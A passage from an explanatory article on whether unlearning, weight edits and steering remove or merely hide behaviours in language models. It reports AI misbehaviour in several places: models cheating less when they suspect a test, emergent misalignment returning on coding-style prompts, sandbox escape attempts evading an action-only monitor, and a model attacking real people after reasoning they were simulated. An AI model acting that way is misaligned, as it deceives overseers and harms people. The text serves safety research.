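- With a smoother output function (GELU), suppression made the output about 20 times smaller but left the score at 0.851. The output was faint but still informative, so there was nothing for the bias to recover.
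- When the first layer could also change during suppression, the internal signal for B shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias left the score at chance.

Some information remained even in the third case. A simple linear classifier reading the model's hidden activations scored 0.511, about chance, but a more flexible one scored 0.722. When the researchers added a little noise, the flexible classifier also fell to chance. A probe may therefore fail only because it is too simple. Even when one succeeds, the traces it finds may be too faint for the model to use.

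The same experiments tested something close to directional ablation. Deleting B's direction from the hidden numbers did remove B as far as the output was concerned (0.499), but the error on A more than doubled. In general, if the two directions have cosine similarity ρ, deleting one leaves this share of the other's squared length:

share kept = 1 − ρ²

The share is 64% at ρ = 0.6 and zero when the directions are exactly opposite. A different linear edit can delete B and keep A intact as long as the directions aren't parallel, but it must amplify some inputs by a factor of at least 1 ÷ √(1 − ρ²), which is 1.25 at ρ = 0.6 and about 7 at ρ = 0.99. Suppressing B at the output avoided this damage because it left B inside the model.

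Samanta and colleagues don't claim that language models follow the same dynamics. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* shows that knowledge can also persist despite unlearning in another small network, whose knowledge researchers can read directly from the weights.

### Relearning some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger's 2024 relearning test set the standard for later work on unlearning. They used three unlearning methods to remove sets of facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, from Llama 3 8B. They then fine-tuned the model on four fifths of each set and tested it on the rest. They considered only runs in which accuracy on other material fell by at most 5%.

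The 88% recovery reported in the first section is the ratio of the unlearned model's accuracy to the original's after the same fine-tuning. Even if unlearning had removed everything, this ratio would stay above zero because guessing among four options gets a quarter of the answers right, but 88% is far above what guessing would give. The facts often came back even after much stronger unlearning that made the model's other abilities collapse.

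The result was different for newly taught facts. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on random birthdays of invented people before unlearning them. These facts also came back in an early version of the work, but its dataset contained an error. With the corrected data, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, though still high for the third. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31% accuracy after the same fine-tuning, so the two methods seem to have erased most of what the model had learned.

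They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes than pretraining (the original training on a huge body of text), so its effects are easier to reverse. With only one such dataset, it is hard to know whether the age of the facts or their randomness made the difference. Still, the result is a reason to distrust any removal method tested only on something the model was recently taught.

Deeb and Roger also checked the test on a model that they knew contained hidden facts. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to conceal them. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and relearning some of the birthdays brought it back to 83%. The test could still miss facts hidden separately in different places in a model, because relearning one would not help recover the others.

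Later methods resist relearning better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared models that had initially forgotten equally well, because otherwise a model that had forgotten less would appear to recover less. On both datasets in that comparison, its method led to lower accuracy after relearning.

### Rounding the weights

People often store a model's weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. This is called quantisation, and it requires no training. With N bits, it divides the range of a group of weights into steps of size

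step = largest absolute weight ÷ 2^(N−1)

and rounds every weight to the nearest step. If the largest weight is 0.8, 4-bit rounding gives steps of 0.1. A weight of 0.32 that unlearning changed to 0.34 becomes 0.3 either way, so rounding erases the change. With 8 bits the steps are 0.00625, and the two values stay apart.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested what this does to unlearned models. With methods designed to preserve the model's usefulness, the models kept 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge on average at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. The table shows how well models answered questions about a set of news articles:

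| Model | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the articles | 63.9 | 54.4 |
| Retrained without the articles | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| Unlearned, with training on material to keep | 28.9 | 50.1 |
| Unlearned, without that safeguard | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The third model showed less knowledge of the articles at full precision than a model never trained on them, but after rounding it showed nearly as much as the model that had not been edited to forget them. The fourth model didn't regain this knowledge, but it had also lost all its knowledge of the material it was meant to keep. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference to the third model, as expected from the step sizes.

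Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to weight changes smaller than one rounding step, but this can't be the whole explanation. Suppose unlearning lowers 100 weights by 0.02 each, and the steps are 0.1 apart. If the weights are spread evenly between the steps, about 80 will round to the same values as before and 20 will drop by a full 0.1, so the average change is still 0.02. Rounding therefore adds noise to a change spread over many weights but doesn't necessarily cancel it. Perhaps this noise affects the original knowledge less than it affects the suppression.

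It is therefore unclear whether rounding would undo a training-free edit. Ablation makes small, coordinated changes to many weights, and their combined effect could remain even if most of the weights round back to their old values. A developer could check this with little effort by repeating the behavioural tests on a 4-bit copy of the edited model.

Newer unlearning methods can reduce this failure. With *KUDA* (2026), the forgetting mostly survived 8-bit and 4-bit rounding, although 4-bit rounding made the models somewhat less useful. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) improved robustness by disturbing only about 0.1% of the parameters during unlearning.

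A model that passes the rounding test can also fail other tests. In one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning reduced Yi-6B's score on the forgotten material from 78.9 to almost zero. The score stayed there after rounding, jailbreaks, other adversarial prompts and worked examples in the prompt. Relearning raised it to 78.2, so a developer who ran only the first four tests could have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

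### Prompts that resemble the original training

The tests so far require access to the weights or activations, but a behaviour can also return when a user happens to write the right kind of prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three training methods for preventing or correcting emergent misalignment, where training on narrow harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. All three made models look well behaved on the standard questions.

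One remedy is to mix the harmful examples with ordinary ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When a system prompt required the answer to be a Python string, as in a programming task, the rate was 22.3%, and for GPT-4.1 it was 31.2%. In a similar experiment with recipes, 20% of which contained fish and a poisonous ingredient, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

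Training on good examples afterwards worked much better. After a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code was trained on 10,000 helpful conversations, its misalignment rate was close to zero on the standard questions and 0.41% with the coding prompt, which is still low but about ten times the rate without the prompt.

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model learns to connect the behaviour with the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that match Hitler's biography, marked by an unusual format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in that format. After training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most models almost never did so without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time with that prompt. Some also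 did so often when told "When roleplaying, be funny!" or even when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

The effect was weaker when the model trained on answers it had written itself. In an experiment with false answers to trivia questions, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to the standard questions were misaligned when it was given the exact training prompt, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Harmless prompts with similar or opposite wording no longer triggered any misalignment.

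*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to predict which prompts bring a behaviour back in Qwen2.5 models. The first was how closely a prompt's wording matched the inoculation prompt, and the second was how closely the activations it produced matched those from training. For misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation with the rate of bad answers was 0.67 for wording and 0.89 for activations. For a harmless habit of writing in capitals, the correlations were −0.24 and 0.90. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests choosing test prompts that put the model in an internal state similar to the one it was in during training.

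These models had all learned the bad behaviour from recent fine-tuning, and none had been given a training-free edit. The closest evidence on such edits comes from the merging experiments in an earlier section, where Zhou and Rodolà diluted a misaligned medical adapter with a harmless one. More of the harm remained on medical questions than on general ones, so a training-free edit can also leave more of a behaviour on prompts that resemble the original training.

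### Two models trained to misbehave

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, presented at NeurIPS) is the most thorough comparison of training methods for suppressing misbehaviour. It uses model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave.

One organism cheats on multiple-choice questions. If the prompt contains a planted hint, such as a claim that an MIT researcher has chosen answer E, the model tends to pick E even though E is wrong. The exploit rate is the share of questions that the model gets right without the hint but answers with the planted option when the hint is present. Training on insecure code made the other organism give harmful answers to many unrelated questions without any such cue.

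The researchers tried several suppression methods, and three matter most here. Supervised fine-tuning used 1,000 questions that contained misleading hints, paired with correct answers. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, had the model write several answers to each question and rewarded the correct ones. Their own method, PEARL, also made the model continue from partly written cheating answers, so that it learned to recover after starting to cheat.

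They then trained the suppressed models again, either on 6,000 examples of reasoning unrelated to cheating or on 2,000 examples of cheating. The table gives exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI:

| Method | After suppression | After unrelated reasoning data | After cheating data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
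| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Training on unrelated data roughly doubled the exploit rate, although it stayed low. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, unrelated data barely raised the exploit rate after supervised fine-tuning (from 3.9% to 4.5%), and supervised fine-tuning also resisted 2,000 cheating examples better than PEARL did. So the best method depends on the model, and a single unrelated dataset is a weak test. The data Glass and colleagues used restored much more refusal, perhaps because it contained a few refusals.

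The original GPT-OSS-20B already followed misleading hints 26.1% of the time, and training on 2,000 organism examples raised this to 70.3%. After suppression, 2,000 more examples raised it only to between 21.8% and 36.3%. If the training runs were comparable, the suppressed models relearned cheating less readily than the original model learned it, which would look like removal by the ratio defined in the first section. But the suppressed models, unlike the original, had also been trained to ignore hints. A fairer comparison would give the original model that same training before teaching it to cheat.

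A model with a low exploit rate can also be broken rather than honest. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the unwanted examples, cut the exploit rate of Qwen3-4B from 71.9% to 0.6%, but the model then correctly answered only 0.7% of the questions that included hints.

Suppression was more durable in the organism with no cue. Supervised fine-tuning cut its rate of misaligned answers from 29.5% to 3.8%, GRPO to 3.2% and PEARL to 1.0%. After training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code, the rates were 14.8%, 6.3% and under 2%. Training on unrelated reasoning data barely changed the rates. He and colleagues think PEARL helps most here because a broad misbehaviour can begin in many ways, and PEARL trains on more of them. Their results don't show that PEARL removed the misbehaviour, but suppression that lasts through 18,000 examples is close to what a developer needs from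 removal.

### From facts to dispositions

Supposedly forgotten facts often return, so edited dispositions may also be hidden rather than removed. Refusal is a disposition, and its return after ablation is consistent with this.

But relearning is weaker evidence that a disposition survived an edit than that a fact did, because a few flattering examples can teach a model to flatter in general, even if the edit had removed the habit.

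Researchers could avoid this problem by training a model to have arbitrary habits, each chosen at random, such as praising poems about rivers but criticising poems about lakes. They would then edit out all the habits, retrain the model on half of them and see whether the other half returned. A general tendency to flatter would not predict which subjects the model favours, so the return of the original pattern would be evidence that it had survived the edit.

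Even then, the habits would come from fine-tuning, as did the birthdays that two unlearning methods seemed to erase. An edit that removed such habits might only suppress a tendency that the model acquired throughout pretraining. This limit applies to every model organism, so experiments with them could make removal look easier than it is.

### When suppression is enough

A developer may only need to suppress a behaviour, not remove it. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety doesn't strictly require removing information, since making it hard enough to reach could be sufficient. If a company runs a model on its own servers and never trains it again, users can't fine-tune it or add vectors to its activations. Suppression also leaves the model able to write flattering dialogue on request.

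This is a good reply to the relearning and clamp experiments, but it doesn't answer the conditional misalignment results. There, the behaviour returned after an ordinary prompt, such as a request for an answer as a Python string, which a user could make without intending an attack. Deeb and Roger also point out that it is hard to show that a model resists every prompt, so they prefer to test for removal. The company also has to avoid undoing the suppression, for example by rounding the weights to save money or by training the model on a new task.

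The reply doesn't apply to open-weight models that other people will fine-tune. The developer of such a model needs the suppression to last through training that someone else chooses, and the ablation of refusal often did not last. Even full removal offers limited protection against someone determined to restore the behaviour, because that person can teach it to the model again.

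## Checking that an edit was made and that it worked

Suppose a company releases a language model and states that it edited the weights to reduce flattery. A user could ask whether the weights contain an edit, whether that edit targets flattery, and whether the model now flatters less. Answering one question doesn't settle the others. In Glass and colleagues' experiments, for example, refusal returned even though the edit meant to suppress it was still in the weights.

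### Subtracting the original weights

For anyone who has the original weights W, subtracting them from the edited weights W′ reveals any edit:

D = W′ − W

The pattern of D is also a clue to the method. A ROME edit changes one matrix, and D is a single column times a single row. Directional ablation changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and the column points along the same direction d each time. Subtracting a task vector usually changes nearly every matrix. If someone averaged models A and B, then

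W′ − A = (1 − λ)(B − A)

so dividing the first difference by the second gives the same number for every weight.

The difference D can also reveal what a rank-one edit was about. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) worked this out for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*. The rank of D, its number of independent columns, generally equals the number of edits in a batch. They find the edited subjects by reversing one step of the editing formula. A ROME edit has the row C⁻¹k\*, so multiplying it by C, ROME's summary of the existing keys, gives back the subject's key k\*. In the earlier example, C had 1 and 4 on its diagonal and the edit's row was (0.6, 0.2), so multiplying them gives the subject's key, (0.6, 0.8).

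Sun and colleagues then run the original model on a list of candidate subjects and pick those whose keys best match what they recovered. This works because a subject's key hardly depends on the sentence around it. On Llama 3 8B, the method found over 99% of the edited subjects. To find the edited question, they look for the one where the model's uncertainty dropped most, since an edit makes the model almost certain of its new answer. Both steps work only if the right candidates are on the lists. They regard the method as a privacy attack, because if a company edits out somebody's phone number and both versions of the model are public, comparing the two can identify that person. An auditor could use the same method to check a developer's description of an edit.

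Ablation is harder to interpret. The difference between the original and edited weights reveals the removed direction d, up to its sign, but not what d represents. An auditor could compute a flattery direction from fresh examples and compare it with d, or run the original model on varied texts to see which ones produce activations furthest along d. Some doubt would remain, as it did about what Jalal-Kamali's clarification direction represented.

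Fine-tuning after the edit adds its own changes to D, which makes the pattern harder to recognise. People can also disguise an edit, so failing to recognise one doesn't prove that none was made.

### Inferring and undoing an edit from the edited weights

An auditor may have only the edited model. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the answers inserted by rank-one edits without using anything else. They replaced the prompt with five fixed, meaningless tokens, put one edited matrix at a time into the model, and trained the other weights in that layer so that the model would output the answer each edit had inserted. After training on 600 matrices, each with one edited fact, they tested the model on new matrices, including edits to 11 kinds of fact absent from the training data.

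Their method for undoing an edit needs no training. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from the largest size σ to the smallest:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

A ROME edit has to outweigh what the matrix already does, so it tends to end up in the largest few pieces, and dropping those should remove it. Suppose the original matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), and an edit adds 10 to the first entry. The edited matrix has rows (11, 0) and (0, 2), and its largest piece is the 11. Dropping that piece leaves rows (0, 0) and (0, 2), which removes the original 1 along with the edit.

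The table gives the results for ROME. The first two columns show how often the trained model named the inserted answer, and the other three show what happened when the researchers dropped the largest pieces.

| Model | Inserted answer named | Same, new kinds of fact | Original answer back, one piece dropped | Original answer back, best of 1 to 15 dropped | Inserted answer remains, 15 dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
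| GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 99.7% | 87.1% | 94.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% | 32.3% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% | 5.5% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 87.5% | 31.9% | 62.9% | 24.5% |

On GPT2-XL, the largest piece points in nearly the same direction as the edit (a cosine similarity of 0.98), so dropping it is usually enough. On Llama 3 8B, the similarity is only 0.20 because the edit is spread across several pieces. In every model, removing the inserted answer was easier than restoring the original, as the small example would suggest. The best number of pieces to drop also differs between models, and an auditor who doesn't know the original answers can't easily tell when to stop.

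The tracing method depends partly on the original model, because Youssef and colleagues made their 600 training matrices by editing that model. Anyone who has the original can more easily find an edit by subtracting its weights from the suspect model's. Someone without it would have to make the training edits on top of the suspected ones, which is harder. Undoing an edit by dropping pieces doesn't require the original model.

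These edits also all concerned facts. An edit that makes a model call cheating creative has the same form as a factual edit, so tracing would presumably return "creativity", but this wouldn't show whether the model now judges cheating differently.

Dropping the largest pieces wouldn't undo a directional ablation, which deletes a component instead of adding a large one. But ablation leaves a trace, because the edited matrix can't write along d (dᵀW′ = 0). An ordinary trained matrix is very unlikely to have a direction it can't write along, let alone the same one as every other matrix that writes to the residual stream. In principle, an auditor could find d without the original weights if the ablation was complete. The auditor couldn't restore the deleted component from the edited matrix alone, because it no longer contains dᵀW.

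### Whether a model can tell that it is being steered

A run-time steering vector leaves the weights unchanged, so inspecting them won't reveal it, but the model itself might detect it. Llama-3.3-70B's self-corrections don't settle whether it can detect steering, because off-topic text alone could trigger them. Researchers sometimes steer a model during a safety evaluation to bring out hidden behaviour. If the model can detect the steering, it may respond to being tested as well as to the vector.

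Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they noticed one. In one trial, Lindsey added a vector built from text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 said it noticed something related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept to it. Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, and other models did so less often. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable but expects it may grow as models improve.

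At that rate, a steered model would not detect the steering in most tests. The rate could be lower still in ordinary tests, because Lindsey's prompt told the model that injection was possible and asked it to look for it. When *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) removed that explanation and asked two open-weight models only whether they noticed anything unusual, detection fell and false alarms rose.

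Training can make models much better at detecting injected concepts. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report such concepts, then tested them on 121 concepts that were not in the training data. Before this training, the models detected 0% to 8% of injected concepts. Afterwards, the best model, Qwen2.5 32B, detected 95.5%, named the concept in 71.2% of cases and gave no false alarms on unsteered prompts. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3%.

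Researchers therefore can't assume that no model will notice steering, but Fonseca Rivera and Africa had trained their detectors only on vectors computed as mean differences. When they built vectors in other ways, one detector, Gemma 2 9B, caught 64% to 96% of those that pointed in directions similar to the mean-difference vectors (cosine similarities of about 0.7 or more) and at most 9% of those that did not (0.29 or less). A test that used an unfamiliar kind of vector would probably still go unnoticed.

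Detecting the steering vector didn't help the models resist it, either, so it would still have its effect in a test. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of the trained models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the models gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the untrained versions did. Part of the reason is that strong steering turned the untrained models' output into gibberish, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also did damage, so someone who trained a model to report tampering would no longer be testing the same model. Without any steering, Qwen2.5 32B went from complying with 1% of harmful requests to 23%, and Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 83% to 13%.

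### Detecting steering or detecting something odd

A model that reports an injected thought may be detecting the injection, or it may only be reacting to something unusual. Lindsey's design can't separate these explanations, because the model's state is unusual on exactly those trials where the researcher injects a vector. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separated them by adding a third kind of trial, with no injection but a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept and related everything to it.

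When the only possible answers were that an injection had occurred or that nothing had happened, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms on normal trials and a fair number of correct detections. They also labelled many of the odd prompts as injections. When Singh and colleagues added a third answer, "the prompt was manipulated", Llama scored near chance and chose injection disproportionately often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also passed the two-answer test and failed the three-answer one.

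Singh and colleagues claim that success in the two-way test isn't evidence of introspection. They don't conclude that the models lack introspection, and they think training could probably teach a model to separate the two cases. To illustrate their claim, they describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activation is longer than some threshold. The rule would often be right without monitoring anything in the usual sense of introspection.

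*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* provides some evidence of a more elaborate process. In Gemma3-27B, it traces detection to features that respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other features that would otherwise produce the answer "No". No single direction explains the result, so the edit isn't just pushing the model towards saying yes. But a general sense of oddness would also involve a circuit that responds to many disturbances, so the two papers are compatible.

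A steered model and its unsteered control need to be tested on the same prompts. If strange prompts and injected vectors cause the same reaction, a researcher who compares a steered model on strange prompts with an unsteered one on ordinary prompts can't tell whether the steering or the prompts changed the behaviour.

Asking a model whether someone has altered it is an even weaker check, because an edit can change the answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that ablating the refusal direction in Gemma3-27B raised detection of injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%, perhaps because the model had learned to deny having thoughts. False alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. So on trials without an injected vector, the ablated model reported nothing unusual about 93% of the time, even though it had itself undergone an edit. (The question was about injected thoughts, so this isn't quite a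 failure to answer correctly.)

### When the model suspects a test

Checking that an edit worked requires observing how the model behaves, whatever its weights contain, and this is becoming harder with the most capable models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models before release, reports that several of the properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. Some are weakening faster than Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) expected, according to their technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

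A model can consider that it is being tested without acting on it, and Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring whether it acts. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that internal readouts tied test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic's report on the model includes little about how those choices changed, so a reader can't tell whether the audit made the model look better or worse than it is.

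One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The previous version's rate only fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the main result comes from a single contrived task, so peralice calls it tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a genuine benchmark task with exploitable flaws.

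Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compares decisions that agents made in safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. Similarly, in a test of flattery, a model that receives a bad poem may be gentle if it guesses that the test measures kindness, and blunt if it guesses honesty.

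This creates a problem specific to edits, because an edit could change how often the model suspects a test and leave its values as they were. Treat peralice's two figures as the cheating rates of a model that suspects a test (7%) and one that doesn't (34%). If it suspects a test in 20% of runs, it cheats in

0.2 × 7% + 0.8 × 34% = 28.6%

of them. If an edit raised suspicion to 80%, the rate would fall to 12.4%, although the model would be just as willing to cheat when it thought nobody was checking. The edit would look like a success.

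Reading the model's written reasoning doesn't solve this. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes tests of an earlier Mythos model in which interpretability tools revealed suspicion in about 29% of transcripts, with nothing about it in the model's scratchpad. Watching real use instead has limits too. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without alerting a monitor that checked only its actions, as 凤凰网 reports. For earlier models, the share was below 15%. (These figures leave out the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try.)

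All of this evidence comes from closed frontier models, while most of the editing experiments used smaller, older open-weight models. Test awareness is therefore unlikely to explain much of what the earlier sections reported, but it is harder to rule out when a developer edits a stronger model.

### What a credible check would combine

The developer should first publish enough detail for others to repeat the edit: the name of the original model, the direction or task vector, the list of edited matrices and the strength. Because a training-free edit is arithmetic, anyone can then recompute the edited weights and compare them with the released files. If they match up to rounding, the edit was made as described, and nobody has to infer the method from the weights. If the edit was built from example texts, publishing those texts would also let others check what the direction is likely to represent.

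The behavioural part needs at least three models: the original, the edited one, and one with an unrelated edit that disturbs the model about as much. All three should face the same prompts under the same conditions. In some runs, the prompt should not mention testing, and in others it should state that the conversation is a test and give a purpose, sometimes the right one and sometimes a wrong one. If the edit changed a value, the edited model should differ from the original in all these conditions, though the size of the difference may vary. If the difference disappears when both models believe they are being tested, or when neither does, the edit may instead have changed how readily the model suspects a test. A developer with suitable tools could check this more directly by measuring that suspicion inside the model before and after the edit.

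An edited model's judgements, self-descriptions and choices need separate tests, and its choices should count most. In a security incident at AISI in July 2026, the model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replicated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently attacked even in cases where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people, so a test of its moral judgements alone would have missed the problem. It also frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated, and the same rule makes sense for an edited model.

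The developer should also compare the two models on a sample of real requests, with users' permission, since these are less likely to look like a test to the model. The check should include the tests for hidden behaviour from the previous section too. Anyone who later fine-tunes or compresses the model has to repeat the behavioural part of the check.

Even if a model flatters nobody in 300 independent trials, its true rate of flattery could still be about 1%, because a model with that rate would pass all 300 trials about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a model that answers a million requests a day would flatter users about 10,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If the model can tell the trials from real use, that assumption fails no matter how many trials the developer runs.
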